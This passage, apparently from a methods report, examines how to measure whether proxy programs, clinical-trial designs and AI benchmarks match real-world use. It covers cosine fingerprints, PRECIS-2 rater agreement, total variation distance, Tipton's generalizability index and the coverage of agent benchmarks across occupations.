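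When counters give much the same readings for every program, matching readings are no evidence that a proxy resembles its parent in particular. Richards and colleagues found that the mix of instruction types was highly similar for all the programs on the Intel machine, whatever their field, but varied considerably on the IBM machine. They attribute this to the Intel counters, which record floating-point arithmetic in less detail.

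The following year, Cook, Aaziz and colleagues shortened the list in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of Proxy Apps and Parents* (April 2022), a report from the same project. They began with 500 counts on the Intel machine. They removed a large family of counts that were always tiny, which changed the angles between programs by a total of 1.4°, out of 22,078° for the whole matrix. They also dropped ten counts that were missing for some programs, leaving 202.

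They ranked these by Laplacian score, which for count *r* is

*Lᵣ* = Σ (*fᵣᵢ* − *fᵣⱼ*)² *Sᵢⱼ* ÷ Var(*fᵣ*),

where *fᵣᵢ* is the value of the count in program *i*, and *Sᵢⱼ* is a weight that is zero unless programs *i* and *j* are close neighbours. A count gets a low score, which is good, if it varies widely across all the programs but little between neighbours. The ranking judges each count separately, so two near-duplicates can both do well. The researchers therefore worked down the list and, each time they kept a count, deleted every remaining one whose correlation with it was stronger than 0.9 in either direction. That left 89 counts, and they tried the best 20 on their own.

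The 20 counts gave broadly the same results as the original 500, with 96% less data. They can be collected in one run of a program, while 500 require at least 15 runs. But the procedure favours counts that preserve the similarities between programs found with the full set, so it doesn't test whether those similarities are correct. It also leaves some overlap. Seven of the final 20 counts concern requests that leave the processor core for the outer cache or main memory, and the filter would keep two counts with a correlation of 0.85.

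Another check suggests that a few large counts dominate the angle. Cook and colleagues counted how many features of each proxy lay more than two standard deviations from the parent's average. miniVite had 72 such features and XSBench only 16, yet XSBench's angle from its parent was much larger (about 60°, against 35° for miniVite). They had expected the opposite and said the discrepancy needed further investigation. One likely reason is that they kept the counts on their original scales, so an event that happens in every cycle carries far more weight than a rare one, even if the rare event stops the processor for hundreds of cycles.

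### How close is close enough?

Richards and colleagues called an angle of up to 10° "highly similar", up to 22° "similar" and above 30° "dissimilar". They set this scale themselves because they had no earlier work to draw on, and noted that the right cut-off depends on the use. A small mismatch in main memory use can affect performance more than the same mismatch in cache use.

Cook and colleagues also had no known right answer to check the scale against. Reviewers rejected a paper based on the 2021 results, mainly because they were unsure the results were accurate. Cook and colleagues responded in April 2022 by comparing cosine similarity with three other measures of distance. Pairs that looked similar on one measure looked similar on all four, but results for dissimilar programs varied. This gives some support to the formula but less to the choice of properties, because all four measures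 used the same counts and would all miss anything the counters do not record.

The data mattered more than the formula. In 2021, miniVite and Vite were 1° apart on the Intel machine, the closest pair. In April 2022, the same versions of both programs were 35° apart when compared using newly collected data and fewer counts.

Setting a threshold requires evidence from outside the score, such as a comparison of kernels. A proxy and parent that spend their time in matching routines should pass, so the evaluator can look for an angle that separates such pairs from the rest. Cook, Aaziz and colleagues (2022) compared four pairs kernel by kernel in the December edition of *Quantitative Performance Assessment of Proxy Apps and Parents*. SW4lite and SW4 share much of their code, and their main kernel behaved almost identically. The kernels of miniVite and Vite also matched well, so the researchers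 suspect the whole programs diverged because miniVite performs only one phase of the algorithm. ExaMiniMD lacks a kernel that accounts for a third of LAMMPS's running time. In miniQMC and QMCPACK, the routines of the main kernel were 36° apart on average, although the most time-consuming routine was similar.

These results do not yield a clean threshold. In April 2022, miniQMC was closer to its parent than miniVite was by whole-program angle, but miniVite was the better match by kernels. Any whole-program cut-off loose enough to admit miniVite on the strength of its kernels would also admit miniQMC. The kernel angles are not fully independent evidence, since they come from the same kind of counters and the same formula as the whole-program angles. Reading the code and timing the routines provide a more independent check.

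A threshold also assumes that the angle stays the same when the input changes. Cook and colleagues tested this in December with two or three inputs for each of three pairs. For ExaMiniMD and LAMMPS, they changed only the problem size, and the fingerprints stayed similar, with slight divergence in the outer caches. They would expect this similarity as long as the larger problem does not overwhelm the cache and memory. Earthquake and plasma problems of quite different kinds also gave similar fingerprints, contrary to the long-held belief that a new input is effectively a new program.

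That evidence is weak. The report describes the fingerprints as highly similar but also gives a range of 20° to 38°, which on the 2021 scale runs from "similar" to "dissimilar". The researchers acknowledge that the result could be an artefact of the problems they chose, and in an earlier small study of a program that refines its grid as it runs, they found that the input mattered. The largest problems may also be too big to test. In the 2019 study of miniQMC, scientists wanted to solve a problem with 1,024 atoms, but the test machine could hold at most 256.

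### Does a similar fingerprint predict running time?

If the fingerprint captures what matters, an engineer should be able to predict the parent's running time on a new machine by timing the proxy there. The project tested five pairs on ordinary processors, and Cook and colleagues report that only SW4lite predicted its parent's running time. In April they had judged six of eight proxies to be faithful. If the five pairs came from those eight, at least two proxies with faithful fingerprints failed to predict their parents' running times.

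In December the researchers tested two pairs of proxy and parent programs on GPUs. ExaMiniMD, a proxy for LAMMPS, took 4.6 times as long as its parent on a tantalum problem and about nine times as long on a tungsten problem. An engineer who used the tantalum ratio to predict LAMMPS's time on tungsten would get about 1,650 seconds, but it took 849. Within each problem, the ratio hardly changed as the researchers went from four GPUs to 64 and enlarged the problem in proportion, so the proxy scaled like its parent. This was an easy test, because both programs' run times stayed almost constant.

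SW4lite was the only proxy that succeeded on ordinary processors, but it failed on GPUs. It took about three times as long as SW4 on one earthquake problem and about half as long on another. This failure is consistent with the 53° angle between their GPU fingerprints in 2021. A proxy's fidelity on one kind of hardware is therefore poor evidence of its fidelity on another.

### Choosing properties for a benchmark

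A company that scores a benchmark against its usage logs can make the same mistakes. If we treat the shares of simple and complex requests as fingerprints, the support company's benchmark (0.8, 0.2) and its real traffic (0.4, 0.6) are 42° apart, which Richards and colleagues would call moderately dissimilar. Suppose an analyst adds five more properties: the share of requests that are in English, typed, under 500 words, without attachments and sent from the home country. If all five are 100% in both the benchmark and the logs, the angle falls to 14°, or "moderately similar", even though the benchmark still picks the wrong model.

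The company can screen properties by checking whether they affect the result. Complexity clearly does, because model A does much worse on complex requests. If A does equally well on requests with and without a greeting, the share of greetings should not count towards a score meant for choosing a model. Duplicate properties are easier to find. Word count, character count and reading time all measure length, so a correlation filter would keep only one of them. A property with no effect on today's models may affect the next one, so the company should keep recording the properties it leaves out of the score.

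To set a threshold, the company could measure two distances that need no judgement about what counts as similar. The distance between two ordinary months of its own logs shows how much real traffic varies. The distance from its logs to a benchmark built for an unrelated business, such as airline bookings, shows what a poor match looks like. If the airline benchmark scores as well as the company's own benchmark, most customer messages share the chosen properties, as with HACC and the ten programs that resembled it more than its proxy did.

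## Can people rate fidelity with a checklist?

People can judge aspects of fidelity that no instrument records, such as whether the doctors in a clinical trial treat patients as they would on an ordinary day, or whether anybody would really send a model the request in a benchmark. With a checklist, they all judge the same points and write down a number. The result is still a property-similarity score, but a person does the measuring, so its usefulness depends on whether two people looking at the same test give it the same rating.

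### Nine questions about a clinical trial

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison. An explanatory trial tests whether the treatment can work under ideal conditions, and a pragmatic trial tests whether it works under usual ones. Researchers who want to inform everyday decisions tend to default to ideal conditions. This complaint was almost fifty years old when *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) offered a checklist to address the problem. More than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers helped develop the checklist, which a team fills in while it can still change the trial's design.

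A team using PRECIS-2 rates a trial on nine domains, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), by comparing it with usual care in the places where doctors would apply the results. *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* divides the domains into three groups of three: who takes part and where, how staff deliver the treatment, and what data the researchers collect and analyse. The *PRECIS-2 toolkit* describes what earns a 1 or a 5 in each domain.

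In an invented example, a trial tests an exercise class for people over 65 who have had a fall. If the class works, ordinary clinics will offer it.

| Domain | What the trial does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Takes anyone over 65 who has fallen, except people with dementia, whom clinics would also treat | 4 |
| Recruitment | Staff invite patients at their normal appointments | 5 |
| Setting | Twelve ordinary clinics | 5 |
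| Organisation | Instructors get extra training, and each class has twice the usual staff | 1 |
| Flexibility (delivery) | Instructors follow a script but may adapt some exercises | 3 |
| Flexibility (adherence) | Staff telephone anyone who misses a class, which clinics would not do | 2 |
| Follow-up | A research nurse visits every month, where usual care has no visits | 1 |
| Primary outcome | Number of falls in a year | 5 |
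| Primary analysis | Includes everyone assigned to the class, whether or not they attended | 5 |

The team then compares the ratings with its purpose. The score of 1 for organisation is a problem here because a clinic without the extra staff may not get the same benefit. It would be a sensible choice if the team only wanted to know whether the class can work at all. Loudon and colleagues do not want every trial to score 5.

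Some domains combine several questions. A trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, measured how well patients recovered the use of their facial muscles, an outcome that surely matters to them. Loudon and colleagues nevertheless suggest a score of 1 for the trial's primary outcome, because three experts graded photographs of the patients on a scale that family doctors do not routinely use. A rater who thought mainly about what the trial measured, rather than how, might well have given it a 4.

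### Do raters agree?

Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017) provide the main evidence for the checklist in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*. They had 19 experienced raters from seven countries each score up to 15 trial protocols. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in ratings comes from differences between the trials and 0 if none of it does. The correlation exceeded 0.65 in seven of the nine domains. The exceptions were recruitment (0.60) and flexibility in adherence (0.57), which the protocols often described poorly.

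These figures almost certainly describe the average rating of a whole panel, not the rating of one person. One of the confidence intervals, for a panel of seven, goes down to −0.54, and a coefficient for single raters could not fall much below −0.2. If the average of *k* raters has reliability *R*, the standard conversion gives the reliability of one rater as

*r* = *R* ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*).

The main results come from 12 raters. For eligibility, the best domain, *R* is 0.89 and *r* is about 0.40; for recruitment, *r* is about 0.11. The average of 12 ratings can therefore be reliable even when individual raters disagree a good deal, but few teams can find 12 experts to read every protocol.

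Agreement between individual reviewers was also poor in a later study. In *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool* (Willis, Shiely and colleagues, 2025), two pairs of trained reviewers, each pair a clinician and a methodologist, scored 30 published trials. Kappa within pairs was at most 0.33 in any domain, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance.

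Part of the difference between the studies may come from the choice of trials. The 2017 protocols were chosen to range from highly explanatory to highly pragmatic, while the 30 later trials were mostly pragmatic. Raters find it easier to tell a 1 from a 5 than a 4 from a 5, so the same people can look much less reliable when the trials are similar. A benchmark developer who tests a checklist on one excellent benchmark and one very poor one will learn little about how well raters can use it to distinguish the similar benchmarks that buyers have to compare.

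Willis and colleagues found more agreement when they counted ratings within one point of each other as a match, with more than 70% matching in eight of the nine domains. But ratings often fall this close by chance. Two people who pick numbers from 1 to 5 at random will land within a point of each other 52% of the time, or 78% of the time if both use only 3, 4 and 5. The study recommends a three-point scale for reviews of published trials. A shorter scale would probably increase exact agreement, though partly because raters would have fewer scores to choose from.

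Discussion brings raters closer together. Loudon and colleagues cite a team of seven who rated their own trial, and the average standard deviation of their ratings fell from 1.16 before discussion to 0.61 afterwards. But people can converge without becoming more accurate. When each of Willis's two pairs of reviewers settled on a consensus score, the pairs agreed with each other no better than individual reviewers had.

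Disagreement between raters matters more when an outsider reads the rating as a measurement of a finished trial than when a team is still designing the trial. If one team member rates delivery as 2 and another as 4, the team has found a part of the plan that its members understand differently, and it can fix the plan.

Missing information is another problem for outsiders. Under the toolkit, designers leave a domain blank if they are unsure, which encourages discussion, but reviewers of published trials may give a 3 when the report has too little detail. A 3 can then mean either that the trial is halfway between ideal and usual conditions or that the report lacks the information needed to judge, so a badly reported trial can look moderately realistic. People inside the project have the missing details, but they also have an interest in the result. *Use of PRECIS ratings in the National Institutes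 of Health* covers five US trials. Investigators rated their own trial and one other, while six staff of the funding agency rated all five. This mix at least lets readers compare insiders' ratings with outsiders'.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the ratings were right. To test that, two of the researchers in the 2017 study labelled each protocol as more pragmatic or more explanatory overall, and the team checked how well the scores in each domain separated the two groups. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pragmatic trial outscores a randomly chosen explanatory one, with ties counting as half. It ranged from 0.57 for organisation to 0.75 for primary outcome, where guessing gives 0.5. The team describes every domain as better than chance, but with only 15 trials, all nine confidence intervals included 0.5. The labels were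 also opinions, and the two researchers initially disagreed about three of the 15. Neither this team nor Willis and colleagues tested whether highly rated trials predict results in ordinary care better than other trials do.

### Would a person really use a model in this way?

That question is in the codebook Bean and colleagues used to review 445 language-model benchmarks. It was the example for an item called "task ecology", where reviewers judged whether a benchmark's task was ecologically valid. Reviewers could choose several answers for a benchmark that covers basic abilities.

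They found that 40.7% of the benchmarks used constructed tasks at least in part, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Another 36.9% used representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions, and 32.3% used partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people on a mock website. These shares add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap, and they leave out the small group of benchmarks that used complete real-world tasks.

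Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. On task ecology they gave the same answer 31.7% of the time, the lowest agreement of any of the 30 items. Bean and colleagues correct for chance with the formula

(*P* − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*),

where *P* is the observed agreement and *k* is the number of possible answers. Their result of 0.146 implies five answers, so two reviewers who guessed would have agreed 20% of the time. The percentages for the whole field may still be roughly right if the reviewers' errors cancel out. The label on any single benchmark is not much better than a guess, and a buyer usually wants to know about a single benchmark.

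Another item in the same codebook shows how much ratings depend on wording. It asked whether a paper compared its results with those from a more realistic setting, and one possible answer was that the benchmark is itself realistic. Reviewers gave that answer for 119 benchmarks, well over twice as many as they judged to use complete real-world tasks. They probably accepted some partly real tasks as realistic. They recorded a comparison for only 23 benchmarks, so evidence of predictive agreement is much scarcer than claims of realism.

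The question "Would a person really use a model in this way?" also leaves the rater to decide what "this way" includes. In the shopping example, the requests came from real people but the shop was fake. Two reviewers who agree on every fact about the task could reasonably disagree about whether to call it real or artificial.

### Narrower questions and written anchors

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, used narrower questions. They wanted to know which parts of a user's interaction with an AI system the popular alignment benchmarks measure. (Alignment here means, roughly, that a system does what its users and operators intend.) Their audit covered ten benchmarks, plus one that tests AI judges, and scored each on eight dimensions:

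- handling unclear requests
- giving the user control over how the model works
- helping the user check the answer
- remembering earlier turns
- establishing shared understanding
- sharing the work of correcting mistakes
- adapting to the individual user
- realistic workflow and oversight

Each dimension has a written definition, or anchor, for scores of 0 (absent), 1 (partial or incidental) and 2 (explicitly measured). For example, a benchmark gets 2 for handling unclear requests if it rewards a model for asking what the user meant, and 0 if it treats every request as complete. Two trained coders who had not written the paper scored each benchmark separately and had to support every score above 0 with evidence from the benchmark's documentation. They first scored two benchmarks as a trial, found two ambiguous anchors and tightened them.

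The coders agreed on 81 of 88 scores, a kappa of 0.85. Many of those were easy zeros, where neither coder saw anything to score. Among the 33 scores where at least one coder did, they agreed on 26, or 79%. Agreement was lowest on unclear requests, where kappa was 0.58, because the coders found it hard to tell incidental clarification from clarification that the benchmark measures. Even so, the coders agreed far more than the reviewers of task ecology did. The two studies differ in many ways, but one difference is that coders can read a benchmark's scoring rules to see whether it awards points for a clarifying question, while reviewers have no document that settles whether a task feels real.

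None of the 11 benchmarks measured one dimension, whether a model helps its user check an answer, and neither did five more that the coders added later.

The coders had high agreement but still gave some odd scores. The anchor for a 1 on workflow and oversight requires a task workflow or the use of tools. Both coders gave a 1 to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, because its prompts came from real users, which is a different property. Both also gave a 1 to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They may have applied the same looser rule instead of the written one, and kappa cannot detect a mistake that both raters make.

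The audit also differs from PRECIS-2 in that it isn't tied to a particular deployment setting. PRECIS-2 compares a trial with usual care in a stated setting, while the audit checks which of eight qualities a benchmark measures, regardless of who will use the system. Vishwarupe and colleagues drew those qualities mainly from research on how people interact with computers, and they accept that another research tradition would produce a different list. A high total therefore shows that a benchmark covers much of their list. A company whose assistant answers one question at a time could ignore several of the items.

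In a separate experiment, they tested whether the missing qualities would matter. They gave three models the same prompts under four sets of standing instructions, and the coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. Instructions to state assumptions and offer ways to check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's rating for helping the user check from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Omitting a product's standing instructions from a benchmark could therefore distort one model's results badly and another's hardly at all. The coders' agreement was mostly high, but it was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and rescored the same transcripts, so it is weak evidence of how well two new raters would agree.

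The company with the support assistant could write anchors like these for its own benchmark. For tools, it might give 5 if the model uses the real billing system with the permissions it will have in service, 3 if it uses a simulated system that returns realistic errors, and 1 if it has no billing system. Wording, customer behaviour and the consequences of a mistake would each need a separate scale. Two employees who did not build the benchmark would rate it independently, cite evidence for each rating, and leave a rating blank if they don't know the answer. They should also rate a few rival benchmarks of similar quality to check whether the checklist can be used to distinguish between them.

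### One number or a profile?

Suppose the company converts its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and the benchmark gets 0.9 for its mix of requests, 0.9 for their wording and 0.1 for tools. There are several ways to combine them:

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | Strength in one property makes up for weakness in another |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.43 | Weaknesses multiply |
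| Minimum | 0.1 | The test is only as good as its worst property |

The arithmetic can't show which assumption is true, because that depends on how the company will use the assistant. If the assistant drafts replies for an employee and never touches the billing system, the 0.1 is irrelevant and all three results are too low. If the assistant issues refunds on its own, the 0.1 may make the whole test useless, and a mean of 0.63 would hide that.

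PRECIS-2 avoids the choice by keeping its nine ratings separate. Loudon and colleagues plot them on a wheel, with 1 near the hub and 5 at the rim, and ask the team to check whether the shape suits the trial's purpose. In the invented exercise trial, the ratings have a mean of 3.4. Dropping the extra staff might raise organisation from 1 to 4, and replacing the nurse's visits with medical records might raise follow-up by the same amount. Either change would raise the mean to 3.8, so you couldn't tell from the mean that only the first makes the trial more useful to a clinic that can't afford more staff.

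Other researchers combine the ratings anyway. *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism*, a review of cancer-drug trials, uses the total PRECIS-2 score to measure how pragmatic a trial is. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?* reviews 54 trials of treatments for age-related muscle loss and reports an overall average of 2.93, close to the middle of the scale. The domain averages are more informative. Organisation averaged 3.86 and eligibility 2.28, so these trials used fairly ordinary staff and resources but selected patients more narrowly than usual care would. The review also added a tenth domain, for the control group, so its overall average is not strictly comparable with one based on the usual nine.

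In the alignment audit, τ-bench and Common Ground have the same total score. τ-bench tests agents that use tools and must follow a company's policies while talking to a simulated customer. Common Ground tests how well a person and a model solve a puzzle together.

| Dimension | τ-bench | Common Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests | 1 | 1 |
| User control | 1 | 0 |
| Help with checking | 0 | 0 |
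| Memory across turns | 2 | 2 |
| Shared understanding | 1 | 2 |
| Correcting mistakes | 0 | 2 |
| Individual users | 1 | 0 |
| Workflow and oversight | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The support company would want τ-bench for its policies and tools, but the totals don't show this. The other two rules, the minimum and the geometric mean, do worse. Every benchmark in the audit scored 0 for help with checking, so both rules would give all of them 0, including TruthfulQA, which scored 0 on everything. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that researchers publish an alignment profile with a statement of which deployments the evidence covers.

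Another weakness of the minimum is that errors in people's ratings tend to lower it. Suppose a test deserves a 3 in all nine domains, and each rating is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, independently of the others. The chance of at least one 2 is 1 − (2/3)⁹, or 97%. The minimum would almost always understate the test's quality, and adding more domains would make this worse. The mean of the nine ratings would usually stay within half a point of 3.

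That stability is a good argument for a single number. A buyer with 50 candidate benchmarks also needs to sort them, and a regulator needs a pass/fail threshold. A profile leaves the weighing to the reader, and a vendor can quote only its best domain. But the developer can keep the profile and still let anyone calculate a total from its nine ratings, which readers couldn't recover from the total alone.

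It is best to publish the profile with each rater's scores, and to calculate a single number only for a stated use. Before seeing the ratings, the company would set a minimum score for each property essential to that use and choose weights for averaging the other properties that matter. If refunds require at least 0.5 for tools, the benchmark fails for that use, however realistic its requests are. For drafting replies, tools don't count, and the same benchmark scores 0.9.

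## How closely do AI benchmarks match real requests and real work?

A company can check, without a panel of raters, whether its benchmark has the right mix of requests. It can sort the benchmark items and its logged requests into the same categories, then calculate how much the two sets of category shares differ.

### What a distance of 0.4 guarantees

For the support company's benchmark and its real traffic, the total variation distance is half the summed differences in their shares of simple and complex requests:

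½ × (|0.8 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.6|) = 0.4.

This is also the fraction of the benchmark that the company would have to replace to get the mix right. In a 500-item benchmark, it would replace 200 simple requests with complex ones.

The distance limits how misleading a success rate can be. In the worst case, a model succeeds on every simple request and fails on every complex one, so moving 40% of the requests from one category to the other costs it 40 points. For any success rates between 0 and 1,

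|success on the benchmark − success in use| ≤ total variation distance.

Model A's actual gap is 0.16, the difference between 82% and 66%. This is well under the distance of 0.4 because A scores only 40 points lower on complex requests than on simple ones, and 0.4 × 40 = 16. One model's lead over another can change by up to twice the distance, since one could lose 40 points while the other gains 40.

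The guarantee is too weak to be much use for rare failures. If a model gives no harmful replies on a benchmark whose distance from real traffic is 0.05, the inequality still allows harmful replies to 5% of real requests. To guarantee a rate below one in a thousand, the company would need a distance below 0.001. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the requests that trigger harm are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all of real use. A test with no harmful replies then puts no upper limit on harm in real use unless the tester can show how the two distributions are related.

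Like reweighting, the inequality assumes that a model does equally well on complex requests from the benchmark and from customers. Finer categories make that more plausible, but if every distinct message had its own category, the benchmark and the logs would probably have no categories in common. The distance between them would then be 1, and the inequality would not limit how much the model's scores on the two could differ.

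### An index from school trials

Education researchers have to compare many properties at once. A trial of a reading programme includes only schools that agreed to join, and Tipton, Spybrook and colleagues found in *Toward a System of Evidence for All* that large schools in big urban districts are overrepresented in such trials. An official in a small rural district needs to know whether the results apply there. Sorting schools into categories soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 combinations.

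The statistician Elizabeth Tipton proposed a solution, the generalizability index, in *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?* (2014). The researcher first chooses properties that might change how well the programme works, such as district size or the share of poor pupils. From those properties, a logistic regression estimates each school's probability *s* of being in the trial. If the trial schools are like the rest, the properties do not help to predict which schools took part, and the probabilities have much the same spread in both groups. The index measures how far the two spreads overlap:

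index = ∫ √(*f*(*s*) × *g*(*s*)) d*s*,

where *f* is the distribution of *s* among the trial schools and *g* is its distribution in the population. The index runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the trial is an exact miniature of the population).

In *The role of sampling and recruitment in improving the policy relevance*, Tipton (2020) suggests rough cut-offs for scores of how similar a trial is to its population. Above about 0.90, the trial is as similar to the population as a random sample of the same size would be, so researchers can use its average result without adjustment. Between 0.50 and 0.90, they should adjust for the differences. Below 0.50, they can't estimate the result for the population without extrapolating.

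For shares in categories, the integral becomes a sum. The support benchmark gets √(0.8 × 0.4) + √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.91, so it passes, even though using it leads to the wrong choice of model. One reason is that two distributions can have a high index and still differ substantially. An index of *b* guarantees only that the total variation distance between them is at most √(1 − *b*²), which is 0.44 when *b* is 0.90.

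The cut-off also suits small samples, which differ from the population by chance. Education trials typically include only 20 to 60 schools or districts (Tipton, *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, 2014). In *How to Measure the Generalizability of Clinical Trials* (2025), Lu and Chen drew random samples from a simulated population of patients described by seven characteristics. The average index was 0.91 for samples of 20, 0.98 for samples of 100 and above 0.99 for samples of 500. By that standard, 0.91 is a poor result for a benchmark with 500 items. The company could set its own cut-off by repeatedly drawing 500 requests at random from its logs and calculating the index for each draw.

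A benchmark with an index in the middle band needs reweighting, which makes the estimate less precise. Only 100 of the support benchmark's 500 items are complex, but after reweighting they account for 60% of the score. The standard error of A's success rate is then 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if 300 of the items had been complex. Reweighting is impossible if a benchmark has no complex items.

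Tipton recommends narrowing the claim when a sample cannot represent the whole population. In a trial of the Open Court Reading curriculum, the sample scored about 0.60 for similarity to all the schools that buy the curriculum. It scored 0.86 for similarity to a subset containing 29% of those schools, mainly in smaller districts with lower incomes and without large Hispanic populations. The researchers could then say where the results applied.

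A sample can match a broad population well but match parts of that population poorly. In *Developing an approach to determine generalizability*, Fellers (2017) pooled the schools from a group of federally funded trials and found a generalizability index of 0.9 for all US elementary schools, but none above 0.90 for any single state. Similarly, a benchmark built from a vendor's worldwide traffic might not match any individual customer's use well.

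### Comparing requests by meaning

Evaluators can avoid categories by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the meaning of a text. A language model produces the vectors, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The benchmark and the logs then become two sets of points, often in hundreds of dimensions.

The sliced Wasserstein distance is one way to compare the clouds. The evaluator draws a line in a random direction, records each request's position along it, and calculates how far the benchmark's points would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. Suppose three benchmark requests lie at 1, 2 and 3, and three real ones at 2, 4 and 6. Pairing them in order gives gaps of 1, 2 and 3, which average to a distance of 2 along that line. The evaluator repeats this for many lines and averages the results.

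The measured distance between a benchmark and real requests depends on the embedding. "Where is my refund?" and "I want the money back" have no words in common, so a method based on word counts places them far apart, while a good embedding of meaning places them close together. An embedding that mostly captures topic might put a polite complaint next to a furious one, even if the model can handle only the polite one. The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every number in the vectors doubles the distance, so a distance of 0.02 means little on its own.

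Kaur used such methods to compare 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, with AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of prompts that ask a model for harmful help. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the texts' distinctive words and by a sentence embedding. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embedding, but between benchmark prompts and real queries it was only 0.057 and 0.055. Both methods show the gap, which suggests that it does not come from a quirk of one embedding. However, any benchmark on a single subject would show a gap like this, just as a company's refund requests resemble each other more than they resemble its traffic as a whole.

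Kaur then measured distances between whole collections, using the sliced Wasserstein distance and a second measure. The two benchmarks, which have much the same purpose, were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur does not say which measure produced these figures.

Kaur concludes that AdvBench and HarmBench both sample a narrow and partly redundant region of adversarial prompts. The distances do not fit that conclusion very well, because redundant benchmarks should be closer to each other than to ordinary traffic. Either the two benchmarks cover rather different requests, or the measure is too coarse to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Measuring the distance between two random halves of the real queries would help settle this by showing how much distance chance alone produces.

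Kaur cautions that the real queries represent ordinary use, so their distance from the benchmarks doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent adversarial traffic, such as deliberate attacks and disguised requests. A benchmark of attacks could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

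### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

No single company's logs can represent work in general. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses the US labour market instead. It compares 1,016 occupations with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks.

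The categories came from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. The researchers built a domain tree, which runs from 23 job families down to occupations and their tasks, and a skill tree, which ends in 41 work activities such as getting information. They gave GPT-5 each benchmark task with both trees and asked it to list every branch that applied. Human annotators agreed with the mappings about nine times in ten, although the main text and the appendix describe this check differently.

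To save money, the researchers mapped only 10,288 of the tasks, taking about 300 from most of the large benchmarks. Three benchmarks contain 68% of all the tasks but make up only 14% of the sample. The results therefore describe the variety of benchmarks more than the full set of tasks. This seems reasonable, since a benchmark with 20,000 similar tasks is not necessarily more influential than one with 300.

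Tasks in the computer and mathematical domain dominate the benchmarks, but that domain accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Lack of digital work does not explain the neglect of other fields:

| Domain | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The imbalance in skills is similar. Many benchmark tasks involve getting information or working with computers, skills that account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each job by the importance of the skill. Few involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

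A simple count of categories would have hidden much of this, because one task is enough to count a skill as covered. By that measure, the benchmarks together cover 85.4% of the skills.

The researchers weighted the labour market in two ways, by number of workers and by total pay. The choice can change which domain looks underrepresented. Suppose an economy has 100 managers earning $120,000 each and 300 care workers earning $30,000 each. Weighted by employment, care work should get three times as many benchmark tasks as management. Weighted by pay, management should get a third more than care work, because managers earn $12 million in total and care workers earn $9 million. A government that wants to know how many people's jobs AI could affect would weight by employment, while an investor estimating the value of the work would weight by pay. In the real data, management is underrepresented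 under both weightings.

Neither weighting measures how much agents are used for each kind of work. If programmers use agents far more than managers do, benchmarks full of programming tasks could match current use quite well and still misrepresent the labour market. Wang and colleagues provide evidence about where developers focus, but only usage data could show whether the same benchmarks misrepresent what agents do today.

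### GDPval starts from the occupations

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), draws its tasks from occupations chosen for their economic weight, whereas benchmarks are usually built from tasks that are easy to specify and grade. It covers 44 occupations across the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the five or so occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and matched each one to the O\*NET list for their occupation to get broad coverage.

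GDPval's 220 public tasks alone cover 47.8% of the domains and 58.5% of the skills in the labour-market study, and none of the other 42 benchmarks covers more of either.

GDPval includes occupations based on their total pay but gives each one equal weight, with 30 of the full set's 1,320 tasks per occupation. An average score across GDPval is not weighted by employment or pay, though anyone with the scores for each occupation could reweight them.

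Experts also rated how representative each task was of their occupation, and the average was 4.43 out of 5. Because they rated each task separately, the ratings don't measure whether the tasks together match the occupation's mix of work. For example, thirty tasks could each be typical of an accountant's work and still all come from the weeks before a tax deadline.

### The right topics at the wrong difficulty

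Tipton uses a simple model to show how much error an unmatched property leaves. If the property changes the result by *b*, the error is *b* times the difference between its average in the sample and its average in the population. Suppose the support company corrects its mix of topics perfectly, but 10% of benchmark requests and 50% of real ones depend on an earlier conversation. If A does 20 points worse on those requests, the benchmark still overstates A's success by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

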